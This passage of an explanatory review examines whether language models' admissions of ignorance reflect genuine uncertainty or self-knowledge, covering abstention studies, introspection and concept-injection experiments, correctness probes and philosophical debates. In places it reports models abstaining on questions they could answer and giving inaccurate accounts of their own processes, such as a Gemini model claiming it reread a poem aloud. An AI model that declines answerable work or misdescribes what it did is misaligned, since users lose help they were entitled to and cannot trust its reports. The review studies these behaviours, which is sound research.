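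Visible cues often predicted the decision at least as well as internal uncertainty did, and some misled the models. Several models passed more often on questions that asked for a number, although they had done better than average on those. Ackerman also found that only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone. These results support a causal role for confidence but suggest that it competes with other influences.

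### An option called "Cerulean"

Ling and colleagues changed the prompt instead of directly changing the model's internal state. They used two sets of logic questions, each of which gives a list of facts and asks whether a conclusion is true or false. A program wrote one set, FLD, which includes facts such as "Kendra is presidential if that greenbottle is a thirstiness". People wrote the other, FOLIO. From each set, they chose 500 questions that could be settled from the facts, half with true conclusions and half with false ones.

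Researchers first asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to answer "True" or "False", then repeated the questions with "Unknown" as a third option. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the questions. When "Triangular" or "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", the models chose the random word almost as often, and the rate never changed by more than 6.2 points. In one reply, a model called "Cerulean" a placeholder for uncertainty.

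Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers abstention and that its wording hardly matters. But adding the same option to four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect, lowering accuracy by only 1.2 points. Labelling the logic answers A, B and C made little difference to abstention, so lettering does not explain why the logic and multiple-choice results differ.

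The researchers accessed the three models through a partner company that ran them on its own servers, and they say the models performed very differently there than the public versions do. The exact figures may therefore not apply to the models most people use.

### How many declined answers the models knew

To find out whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues returned to the logic questions that had received "Unknown" and removed the option. The models got 66.1% right, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't mean that they knew two-thirds of the answers. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses between "True" and "False". If α is the share it knows, then

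share right = α + (1 − α)/2

so α = 2 × 0.661 − 1, or about 32%. The figure ranges from 5% to 67% for different combinations of model and question set.

Even 32% may be too high. The second prompt included instructions to pay more attention and overcome any limits of ability, and an assurance that the question could be reasoned out, so a model might solve a problem that it could not solve before. The first results also imply a lower figure, because adding the option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points while the models abstained on 34.5% of questions. If the option did not affect their other answers, they had originally got about 57% of the declined questions right, and α is only about 15%.

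The same assumption gives an estimate of how often the models guessed before they could abstain. Half of all guesses should be wrong, so the share of answers that were guesses is twice the error rate. The table compares this estimate with how often each model abstained.

| Model and questions | Right without the option | Implied guesses | Abstained with the option | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
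| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78% | 43% | 42% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 62% | 76% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 77% | 47% | 39% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87% | 26% | 19% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84% | 32% | 22% | 93% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88% | 24% | 15% | 94% |

In every row, the model abstained slightly less often than it seems to have been guessing. When the models could abstain, the answers they gave were 91% accurate on average, compared with 79% without the option. By this measure, they chose their abstentions better than GPT-4o did in the DeepMind study. The assumption is crude, because a model can also reason confidently to a wrong conclusion, and some abstentions clearly fell on questions the model could answer. But there is little evidence here that the models abstained too often overall.

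They also weaken what Ling and colleagues call the clearest single case against genuine uncertainty. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on 69% of the FLD questions, even though it had answered 62% correctly when it couldn't abstain. But each question has only two possible answers, so 62% is not far above chance. When the model had to answer the questions it had declined, it got 52.5% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

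The estimate for GPT-4o in the DeepMind study depends on a similar assumption. The model would have correctly answered about 60% of the questions it declined. If it guessed evenly among four options whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew the answers to roughly 46% of the declined questions. If it could rule out two options, as it might with "Golden Gate", it knew only about 19%.

### "Undetermined" is also an answer

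In a logic problem, "Unknown" can mean that the facts do not settle the conclusion. The instructions encouraged this reading by asking whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined ("uncertain" in the FOLIO version). A model that fails to find a long proof may wrongly decide that no proof exists. Its "Unknown" is then a false claim about the problem, even though the model could truthfully have said "I don't know".

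The models' explanations fit this reading. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, their answers cited insufficient facts in 94.6% to 100% of cases, and almost never the difficulty of the problem. The researchers interpret this as the models' failure to recognise their own ability. The models could equally have concluded, wrongly, that the facts were insufficient and then reported that conclusion accurately.

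One of the study's examples shows how this can happen. Jack is described as either a human or a phone, and other facts establish that he is human. The dataset labels the claim that he is an iPhone "False", which follows only if "either … or" rules out being both. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues say that this reasoning matches the label "False". But showing that a claim *need not* be true doesn't show that it *is* false, so "Uncertain" was consistent with the model's reasoning.

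The wording of the instructions also accounts for the result with random words. When the list of answers offered "Cerulean" instead of "undetermined", the instructions still mentioned "undetermined" as a possibility, so a model could infer what "Cerulean" meant. The substitution shows that models can work out the meaning of an unfamiliar label from context. To show that the meaning is irrelevant, the researchers would have had to remove the other references to an undetermined answer too.

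The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when a problem really was undetermined (85.1%) than when it had a true or false answer (34.5%). On FLD, they chose it more often as problems required more steps. Ling and colleagues accept that difficulty strengthens the effect, but note that abstention could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps.

The abstentions were also stable. Across three repeats of the declined questions, the models chose "Unknown" every time for 66.1% of them, compared with the 8.2% expected if each attempt were independent. This rules out random variation in sampling, but it doesn't distinguish a fixed bias from stable uncertainty, because a model that fails to find a proof once will probably fail again.

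### Instruction tuning and model size

Ling and colleagues trace the effect mainly to instruction tuning, the supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. They examined three versions of Olmo-3-7B with a logit lens, which reads the activity at each layer as if it were the final output. In the instruction-tuned version, adding the option to answer "UNKNOWN" raised the score of that answer relative to the others by an average of 13.9 in the last eight layers. The increase was 4.7 in the base version and 0.63 in a version trained from the base model with reinforcement learning.

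The difference is large, but any model that follows instructions should give more probability to an answer after the prompt lists it as an option. Instruction tuning could produce the increase by making the model better at using the prompt. The researchers also did not look for the correct answer in the middle layers, so the test doesn't establish their stronger claim that later layers override an answer the model already has.

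Their comparison of base and instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models is closer to what a user would see. In the two smaller sizes, instruction tuning increased both accuracy and abstention on answerable logic questions. On FLD, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 more points of abstention. In the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models, instruction tuning still improved accuracy, but the base and tuned versions abstained at nearly the same rate.

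Larger instruction-tuned models therefore showed less of the effect. The gap between them and base models also closed because larger base models abstained more often. Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the tendency to abstain in small models, but these results don't show that it is the only source.

Ling and colleagues suggest that the problem may come from training examples, where the answer "Unknown" looks the same whether a question has no answer or was too hard for the model. The model could then learn that "Unknown" is generally acceptable when a question is difficult. They did not test this by training models on examples that distinguished the two cases.

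### Which findings conflict

Much of the evidence is compatible with both accounts. A prompt's wording can set how much confidence a model needs before it answers, while the model's uncertainty influences which questions fall below that level. Kumaran tested part of this by removing the cautionary wording from the later prompt. The models then abstained less, but still more often after wrong answers than after right ones. On the logic questions, abstention also increased with difficulty, although the wording stayed the same.

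The broader claims do conflict. If an extra option were enough to trigger abstention, it should also do so on multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.4-nano got only 50.6% of one difficult set right, yet chose a plain "Unknown" for only 5.6% of the questions. The four models in the DeepMind study chose the abstention option for 27% to 82% of their multiple-choice questions. The warning in their prompt is a likely reason for the higher rates, although the questions and models also differed. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain GPT-5.4-nano's abstention rate either, because a model that misses about half the questions should often be uncertain.

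The two studies also disagree about whether pattern-matching can explain abstention. Kumaran and colleagues say they ruled out surface features of the questions, but their controls did not cover the wording of the instructions, to which Gemma was very sensitive. Ling and colleagues say models imitate abstention, but imitation alone does not explain why the models they studied mostly declined questions they had been doing badly on. In the experiments on Gemma 2's chat version, removing an unknown-name feature made refusals much rarer even though the prompts stayed the same, which is also hard to explain by imitation alone.

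To separate the accounts, an experiment would have to vary the model's knowledge and the prompt's wording independently. Researchers could teach two copies of a model different sets of invented facts, then ask both copies about all the facts. Only one copy would have been taught the answer to each question, so the question's difficulty and phrasing could not explain a difference between the copies. Researchers would ask every question with several sets of options, including a plain "I don't know", a random word with no explanation, and separate choices for "the question has no answer" and "I cannot answer it". Some prompts would urge caution and others would not.

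If uncertainty causes the abstentions, each copy should abstain mainly on the facts it did not learn, whatever the option is called. Cautious wording should also increase abstention most where the model's confidence is near the threshold. If the models are following a surface pattern, they should choose an extra option about equally often on learned and unlearned facts.

The researchers could then steer both copies along a confidence direction taken from prompts with no abstention option. Steering toward lower confidence should make a copy choose "I cannot answer it" more often, even for facts it has learned, without making it more likely to choose an irrelevant extra word. If it chose the irrelevant word just as often, the direction would probably represent a general tendency to avoid the real answers, and the steering would be poor evidence that uncertainty causes abstention.

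## Whether the statement expresses self-knowledge

When a person says "I don't know the capital of Burkina Faso", they are describing their own knowledge. A model's "I don't know" might instead reflect a judgement that the question looks obscure, which an outsider could also make. Showing that an internal state causes the statement does not establish self-knowledge, because a judgement about the question is also an internal state.

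Philosophers call the special way people know their own minds "privileged access". *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to go by what you do and say. To test for privileged access in a model, researchers ask it to predict something about itself, then ask a second model, with the same information about the first, to predict the same thing. If the first model predicts no better than the second, it may be using only what an outsider could use.

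### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test on simple features of a model's replies. For example, a model might have to complete "Near the summits of Mount" in one prompt and, in a separate prompt, predict what the second character of its completion would be. If the model would write "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

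Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. So the researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The table shows their accuracy on kinds of prompt not included in the training.

| Model being predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
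|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A lack of data doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it examples of predictions about its new behaviour. The training also changed how it replied to other prompts. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

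The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves, first working out internally what they would write and then extracting the second character. This would explain why the ability was so limited. The models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, perhaps because a whole review is too long to work out before the first word. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

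Self-simulation would be only a partial basis for "I don't know". A model might predict that it would name Sydney as the capital of Australia, but it would still have to judge whether Sydney is right. An answer's correctness depends on the world, unlike properties such as its second character, which depend only on the answer. Binder and colleagues note this difference.

A model might also predict itself well only because of similarity, since a predictor may do better on any model whose habits it shares, and GPT-4o and Llama differ in both training and habits. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

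Researchers gave language models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, and by asking it which was the better English sentence. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model. The experiment found no closer match. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing between two possible next words, gave the same result.

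A near-twin is a demanding comparison because a model that used its own probabilities to answer would predict its twin's nearly identical ones almost equally well. But models also had no special advantage in predicting their own probabilities over those of less similar models, once the researchers accounted for the degree of similarity. This finding is compatible with *Looking Inward*, where self-prediction was poor before training. It counts against the idea that asking an ordinary model about itself is enough to make it use its internal state to answer.

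Later results are also mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how their replies would change if the prompt were different. The training worked, but each model learned to predict the other's changes as well as the other model did. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own tendencies, although the ability did not transfer easily between tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that models can have privileged access for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

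### Noticing a planted concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model has access to its internal state more directly than comparing predictors does, by changing that state and asking the model about it. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. The model could not tell from the text whether a given trial included an injection.

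To inject the concept of dust, Lindsey recorded a model's activity just before it responded to "Tell me about dust", subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference to the model's activity during the test. Other concepts were injected the same way. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two strongest performers in these 2025 experiments, detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. The released Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

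Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Lindsey also added the same patterns while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the model did not say "yes" more often. Most trials failed, however. In one, Lindsey injected the concept of an ocean, and the model denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the reply without leading to a correct report, much as a model can register an unfamiliar name and still answer confidently.

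*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of cases at any layer. Qwen's wrong answers were "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of which concept the researchers had injected. The paper concludes that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

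Such a signal could still support an admission of ignorance, because "I don't know" does not have to specify the missing fact. But the signal would need to respond to ignorance rather than to anything unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested how specific the reports of injection are by adding trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. When the models were also given the option of answering that the prompt had been manipulated, neither could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

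Singh and colleagues also argue that accurate reports alone would not establish introspection in a strong sense. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a model's activity became unusually large. Its reports might be accurate and depend on an internal state, but the program would not represent that state as its own. Lindsey lists such a representation as one of four requirements for introspective awareness, and says the experiments do not demonstrate it directly.

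Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how hard it is to detect a disturbance added to a model's internal activity. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activity on one of them, and asked it which one. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a simple probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. But the probe had scored 37.2% even before training, when the network's weights were random. The disturbance was four times the usual size of the model's activity and evidently left an obvious trace. Success at reporting it is therefore weak evidence that a model can report something as subtle as a missing fact.

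Some models may detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the activity associated with refusals raised the detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Post-training can teach models to make such reports, but it can apparently also suppress them.

### Predicting whether one's answer will be right

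The relevant test for "I don't know" is whether a model predicts its own success better than an outsider does. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) compared two models pretrained on different text and found only a small advantage for self-prediction. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested larger models and found no advantage. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from a question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

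These figures are less informative than they look, because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, and predicting success every time would have been about as accurate. The two predictors may have been equally accurate because neither found much useful information. But the researchers saw similar patterns with other models and methods. When they also showed the predictors Llama's answers, Qwen judged them more accurately than Llama did, presumably because Qwen knew more about the subjects.

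Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suggest why such comparisons show so little. Their three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions. A model can therefore predict another model's success well by assuming that the other will get the same questions right as it does. To remove this advantage, the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

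Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the activity of either that model or another model as it read the question. On factual questions where the models differed, the probe on the model's own activity did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. It had no consistent advantage in mathematics. The researchers link this difference to memory, because models vary in which facts they can retrieve, while the difficulty of a calculation may be much the same for all of them.

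The selection of questions may exaggerate the gap. A probe on Gemma's activity may partly detect whether Gemma will succeed, which is the wrong prediction for the other model on these questions. But this could happen only if Gemma's activity contained information about its own success. The result is therefore good evidence that models contain some private information about what they can recall, but it doesn't show that they use this information when they say "I don't know".

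### A model that is consistently wrong

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They used ten open models and multiple-choice questions from general science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model predicted its accuracy on a question before answering it. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the correct option.

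On topics kept out of the training, the confidence that models stated in words before this training was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation rose to 0.73, and it improved for every model and dataset. The second figure comes from a probe on the model's last layer, trained together with a small set of added parameters, so the two figures differ in how confidence was measured as well as in training. The network could no longer answer questions with the added parameters in place, so the predictor was in effect a modified copy assessing the original model, rather than an assistant that had learned to describe itself in conversation.

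A correlation of 0.73 could arise in more than one way. The researchers therefore also measured output consistency, which describes how far a model concentrates its probability on one option. If H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options,

output consistency = 1 − H / log M

This measure is 0 when all the options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. It doesn't depend on which option is correct. For example, a model might answer three questions about capital cities, each with four options.

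| Country | The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris 97%, the others 1% each | 97% | 0.88 |
| Australia | Sydney 97%, Canberra and the others 1% each | 1% | 0.88 |
| Burkina Faso | 25% each | 25% | 0 |

A consistency check would catch the guess about Burkina Faso. It would pass the wrong answer about Australia as readily as the right one about France, because the model gives both equally consistently. If the model were asked about Australia a hundred times, about 97 of the replies would say Sydney, so nothing in its own answers would show that Sydney is wrong.

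On the science and medical questions, the trained predictors behaved much like a check of how consistently the model answers. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, predictions on new medical topics correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. None fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's true accuracy was often lower.

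In arithmetic, the same model's predictions showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic topics kept out of training were very similar to those in it, while the new medical and scientific topics, such as ophthalmology or philosophy, were more distinct. When Yax and colleagues tested the predictors trained on arithmetic with science and medical questions, the predictions also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions moved further from accuracy and closer to consistency as the questions became less like the training data.

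The researchers describe following consistency as first-person metacognition, because the model detects how settled its own answer is. This ability developed early in training and carried over to new subjects. They compare following accuracy to third-person knowledge, because an observer who had seen many of the model's results could also learn that it is good at multiplication and poor at some branch of medicine. This kind of knowledge developed later and did not extend far beyond the training questions.

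The distinction is plausible, but it rests on how the two signals generalise. A second model trained on the same labels might also learn to predict which questions the first model answers inconsistently, so comparing the two models would test the distinction more directly. The study covers fairly small models that chose an answer without reasoning. A model that can work through a problem or search for evidence has other ways to find a mistake.

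If the interpretation is right, an "I don't know" that follows consistency is about the model, but it reports only that the model has no settled answer. The model would tend not to say it in place of the false answers that Cheang and colleagues traced to strong associations, such as that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Yax and colleagues think this limit may be hard to avoid, since a model trained on text with errors can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. They also cite evidence that people's confidence in what they perceive follows their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

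### A minimal sense of introspection

A model could also check its consistency by writing out several answers and comparing them. Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a deliberately modest definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects that state to the report.

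Comșa and Shanahan apply this to two replies from Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then said it had "read the poem aloud several times" while revising it, which it had not done. They conclude that the description imitates human writers and is not introspective.

In the other case, Gemini wrote a sentence and then judged whether its sampling temperature, which controls how random its wording is, was high or low. It correctly judged the temperature to be low after writing that elephants are the largest land animals, and high after writing about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love. The temperature affected the style, and the style led to the report, so this case meets the definition. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could report its uncertainty in a similar way, by sampling several answers and measuring how much they differ.

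*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes the temperature of a sleeping person who has a fever, then shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now give an accurate report that was caused by the fever, but they have not introspected. The paper proposes that introspection must give more reliable information about an internal state than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less.

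Another experiment tested the temperature reports of four GPT and Gemini models. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, and they reported a low one when asked for a factual sentence. They were no better at judging their own sentences than at judging other models' sentences, and did no better than chance at either.

For a user who wants a reliable "I don't know", comparing samples may be good enough, even though an outsider could do it too. A model that meets the stricter definition would be more useful, because it could warn the user immediately, while an outsider would need many samples to do as well. Both sides' judgments about particular reports depend on evidence. Comșa and Shanahan would have to withdraw the label from a report if the causal connection turned out to be missing, and Song and colleagues accept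 that *Looking Inward* found some evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models.

### Whether a model can assert its ignorance

Some philosophers and linguists question whether a model's "I don't know" is an assertion, or even whether it means anything to the model. On this view, the statement might still be useful evidence about the model, just as a thermometer can be reliable without telling anyone anything in the way a person does.

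The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. In their best-known example, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to reply in place of one of the islanders. It can make small talk, but when the other islander asks how to use some sticks to fight off a bear, it cannot help because it has never encountered the things the words refer to.

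On Bender and Koller's account, a base model's "I don't know" is a form whose meaning the reader supplies. The phrase could still be reliable, as a pattern in the messages of the octopus in their thought experiment might be. They argue from what training on form alone leaves out, so fluent answers would not refute them. Today's models would give sensible advice about the thought experiment's bear attack, but a defender could reply that the training text already described such situations.

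Bender and Koller's argument is more open to evidence about later training, because they allow that a system might learn some meaning from form combined with other kinds of data. "I don't know" is unusual because it describes a condition inside the model, its failure to recall a fact, whereas the coconut in their example is outside the octopus. When developers pair the phrase with questions that this model gets wrong, they connect it to the condition it describes. This addresses the missing connection with the world, but it does not establish that the model intends to communicate anything, which their definition of meaning also requires.

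Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), focus on truth rather than meaning. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for whether it is true, as distinct from lying, which tries to hide the truth. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which does not. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit because the system's purpose is to produce convincing text. They apply this to its true statements as well as its false ones, so even a correct "I don't know" would count.

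Whether a model is indifferent to truth depends on what indifference means. If it means that the output does not vary with the truth, experiments can test it. That description fits the model that Kang and colleagues trained to say "I don't know" regardless of whether a question was familiar, but not the one they trained to say it about unfamiliar questions. If indifference means that the model does not *care* about truth, reliability will not change the mind of someone who defends the claim that models are indifferent. The defender can say that the developers cared and built a system that reflects their concern. The disagreement is then about whether a system can have such a motive at all.

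Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds instead suggest, in *Role play with large language models* (2023), thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, with the model able to continue the same conversation as many different characters. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the object may change, though each one fits the earlier answers. The chatbot had not settled on an object when it said it had.

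On the role-play account, a model that says "I don't know" is speaking as a character. The statement may be false of the underlying model, which might have produced the answer if the prompt had asked it to respond as an expert. It can still be reliable if training has produced an assistant character whose admissions of ignorance match what the model can recall. The role-play account is therefore compatible with most of the evidence about internal signals. An experiment could test how much the role matters by having the same model answer the same questions as a modest assistant, a boastful expert and a small child. If its admissions of ignorance depended on the role and hardly at all on what it could recall, they would be poor evidence about the model.

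Shanahan and co-workers also distinguish making something up from saying something false "in good faith", which happens when the model has a wrong fact stored in its weights. Their test is to regenerate the reply many times, since invented answers will vary widely and good-faith errors will hardly vary. Output consistency measures the same difference. A character with a good-faith false belief has no more reason to say "I don't know" than a sincere person who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Comșa and Shanahan add that being able to imitate introspection does not rule out a real capacity for it, so role play need not exclude self-knowledge.

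In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a system must meet two requirements to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice in which speakers are held responsible for what they say. In their view, a base model fails the first requirement, while a model fine-tuned for correctness may meet it but still fails the second.

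The first requirement makes post-training philosophically important in a way that the other accounts do not. A model may produce the words "I don't know" both before and after fine-tuning, but only afterwards might their function be to describe what the model can answer. Evidence about how developers chose the examples or rewards is therefore directly relevant. Training that ties the phrase to the model's own errors would be more likely to give it this function than training that rewards a cautious tone regardless of what the model knows.

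Accuracy alone could not satisfy the second requirement. Training can penalize a false "I don't know", which resembles a sanction, but the penalty comes from the training procedure, not from the people the model later speaks to. A user who catches a chatbot pretending not to know something can complain or stop using it, but it is debatable whether either response holds the chatbot itself to account. Butlin and Viebahn also consider cases where people use an AI system to make assertions on their own behalf. If a company's chatbot tells a customer "I don't know", the company might be the one that has to answer for it, even if the statement depends on something only the model could detect.

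## How much next-token prediction explains

Butlin and Viebahn argue that base models don't make assertions, partly because of how those models were trained. In public debate, people often make a blunter argument from training, that a language model only predicts the next word and so its "I don't know" is just a probable string of words.

This argument combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that pretraining adjusted the model to raise the probability of whichever token came next. The second is that the finished model works by tracking which words tend to follow which. The third is that no system trained this way could do certain things, such as register what it doesn't know. The first claim is true of every base model, but it doesn't settle whether the other two are true.

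### Recombining text or modelling its subject

Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* in June 2025 that models produce text by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper quotes this in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) as an example of a common view, whose supporters also call models "stochastic parrots". On this view, a model recombines pieces of its training text, and what looks like knowledge of lakes or footballers is only knowledge of sentences about them.

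Others argue that good prediction requires a model of whatever the text is about. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, imagines a transcript in which a student questions a physics professor, who thinks in silence before answering. The transcript omits the thinking, so a program predicting the answer must somehow make up for what is missing. Arithmetic provides a clearer example. A person can fill a page with large numbers and their prime factors by choosing the primes and multiplying them. To predict the factors from each number, a program has to factorise it, which is much harder than multiplying the primes.

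These examples describe what a perfect predictor would need. A real model can lower its loss on the professor's transcript by learning that professors often begin with "Well", and it may never learn the physics. To find out whether a model has learned the subject or a shortcut, researchers have to look inside it or test it where the shortcut fails.

Anthropic researchers examined how Claude internally predicts where a line of text will break. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) explains that the model tracks how many characters the current line contains and compares this with the expected line length. It represents these numbers as positions along curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction, but the model does it by counting and comparing.

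The same blog post compares pretraining with evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, even though people don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. The analogy supports distinguishing a training objective from the computation it produces. It doesn't show that the computation amounts to thought, and counting characters is much simpler than modelling the world.

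In reply to Harper, Piper attributes almost all of the intelligent behaviour of today's chatbots to the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. When Piper asked GPT-2, an early base model, who was president in 1880, it continued the sentence with invented history and never answered. A reader objected that every model still outputs probabilities for the next token and gets nearly all its information from the base model.

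After reinforcement learning, a model still outputs next-token probabilities, as the reader says, but they no longer estimate how some body of text continues, because training has changed them to increase reward. Piper's "almost all" is also too strong, since GPT-2 is a very weak model and the question came without examples. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested could answer trivia when the prompt showed them how, and Gemma 2 had features for unfamiliar names before any chat training.

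### Producing one word at a time

Some people think the limit lies in the way models write, committing to each word before choosing the next. Kalai and colleagues argue that, from a purely statistical perspective, this is no more significant than the fact that a human speaker produces one word at a time. Any set of probabilities for whole texts is equivalent to a set of probabilities for successive words:

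p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Writing one word at a time does not rule out any pattern of replies, including one in which the model admits ignorance exactly when it should. Suppose a model should reply "I don't know" 30% of the time, "I think July" 10% of the time and "July" 60% of the time. It can begin with "I" 40% of the time and follow "I" with "don't" 75% of the time, so that 30% of its replies are "I don't know" (0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3).

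Kalai and colleagues say that this argument ignores computation. Writing word by word may matter there because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may have to start a reply before working out how to end it. Reasoning models reduce this problem by writing out their working first.

The error bound that Kalai and colleagues prove applies to any model fitted to text, whether or not it generates text one word at a time. A model that matches its text well will guess at facts it has not learned and repeat people's common mistakes. These results limit what a base model tends to output, but they don't determine what it can represent internally.

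### Abilities that appear with scale

Much of the debate about what prediction can produce concerns "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines these as abilities absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. Typically, performance stays near chance as models grow and then rises well above it. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), gives the example of three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% in a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

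Wei and colleagues include a form of self-assessment in their list of emergent abilities. They cite experiments by Kadavath and colleagues on P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. P(True) outperformed a more standard measure of confidence only in the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. This means that one technique gained an advantage over another with scale, but smaller models could still have had useful information about their answers. Nakkiran and colleagues later found good calibration in base models with a billion parameters or fewer.

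Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score answers. If a correct answer needs *L* tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, its chance of getting the whole answer right is roughly

accuracy ≈ pᴸ

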